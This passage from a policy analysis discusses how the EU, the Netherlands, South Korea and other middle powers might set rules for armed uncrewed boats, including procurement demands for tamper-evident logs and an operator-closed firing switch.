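Romansky wants the European Union and its smaller members to take the lead, drawing on the EU's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk and sets up bodies to oversee them. The Act exempts military systems, so governments would have to adapt its methods for armed forces. She also recommends an oversight body built around sharing information. RSIS thinks the Netherlands and South Korea could keep REAIM going without the United States or China if the next summit works on putting limits into practice instead of writing a fourth document. It is less hopeful about permanent institutions,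 since states are wary of paying for them.

The Netherlands and South Korea are not rivals, so an agreement between them does nothing directly about a clash between American and Chinese boats. European governments that depend on American protection have also shown some reluctance to act before Washington does. But middle powers buy a large share of the world's weapons. If a dozen of them refused to buy armed boats without a tamper-evident log and a switch that an operator has to close before the boat can fire, manufacturers would have a commercial reason to build both, and some of those manufacturers also supply the American navy. Chinese and Russian shipyards would be under much less pressure to do so. Middle powers also have rivalries of their own. India and Pakistan, which used drones against each other in May 2025, need a rule for uncrewed craft more urgently than most of the states that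 signed in A Coruña.
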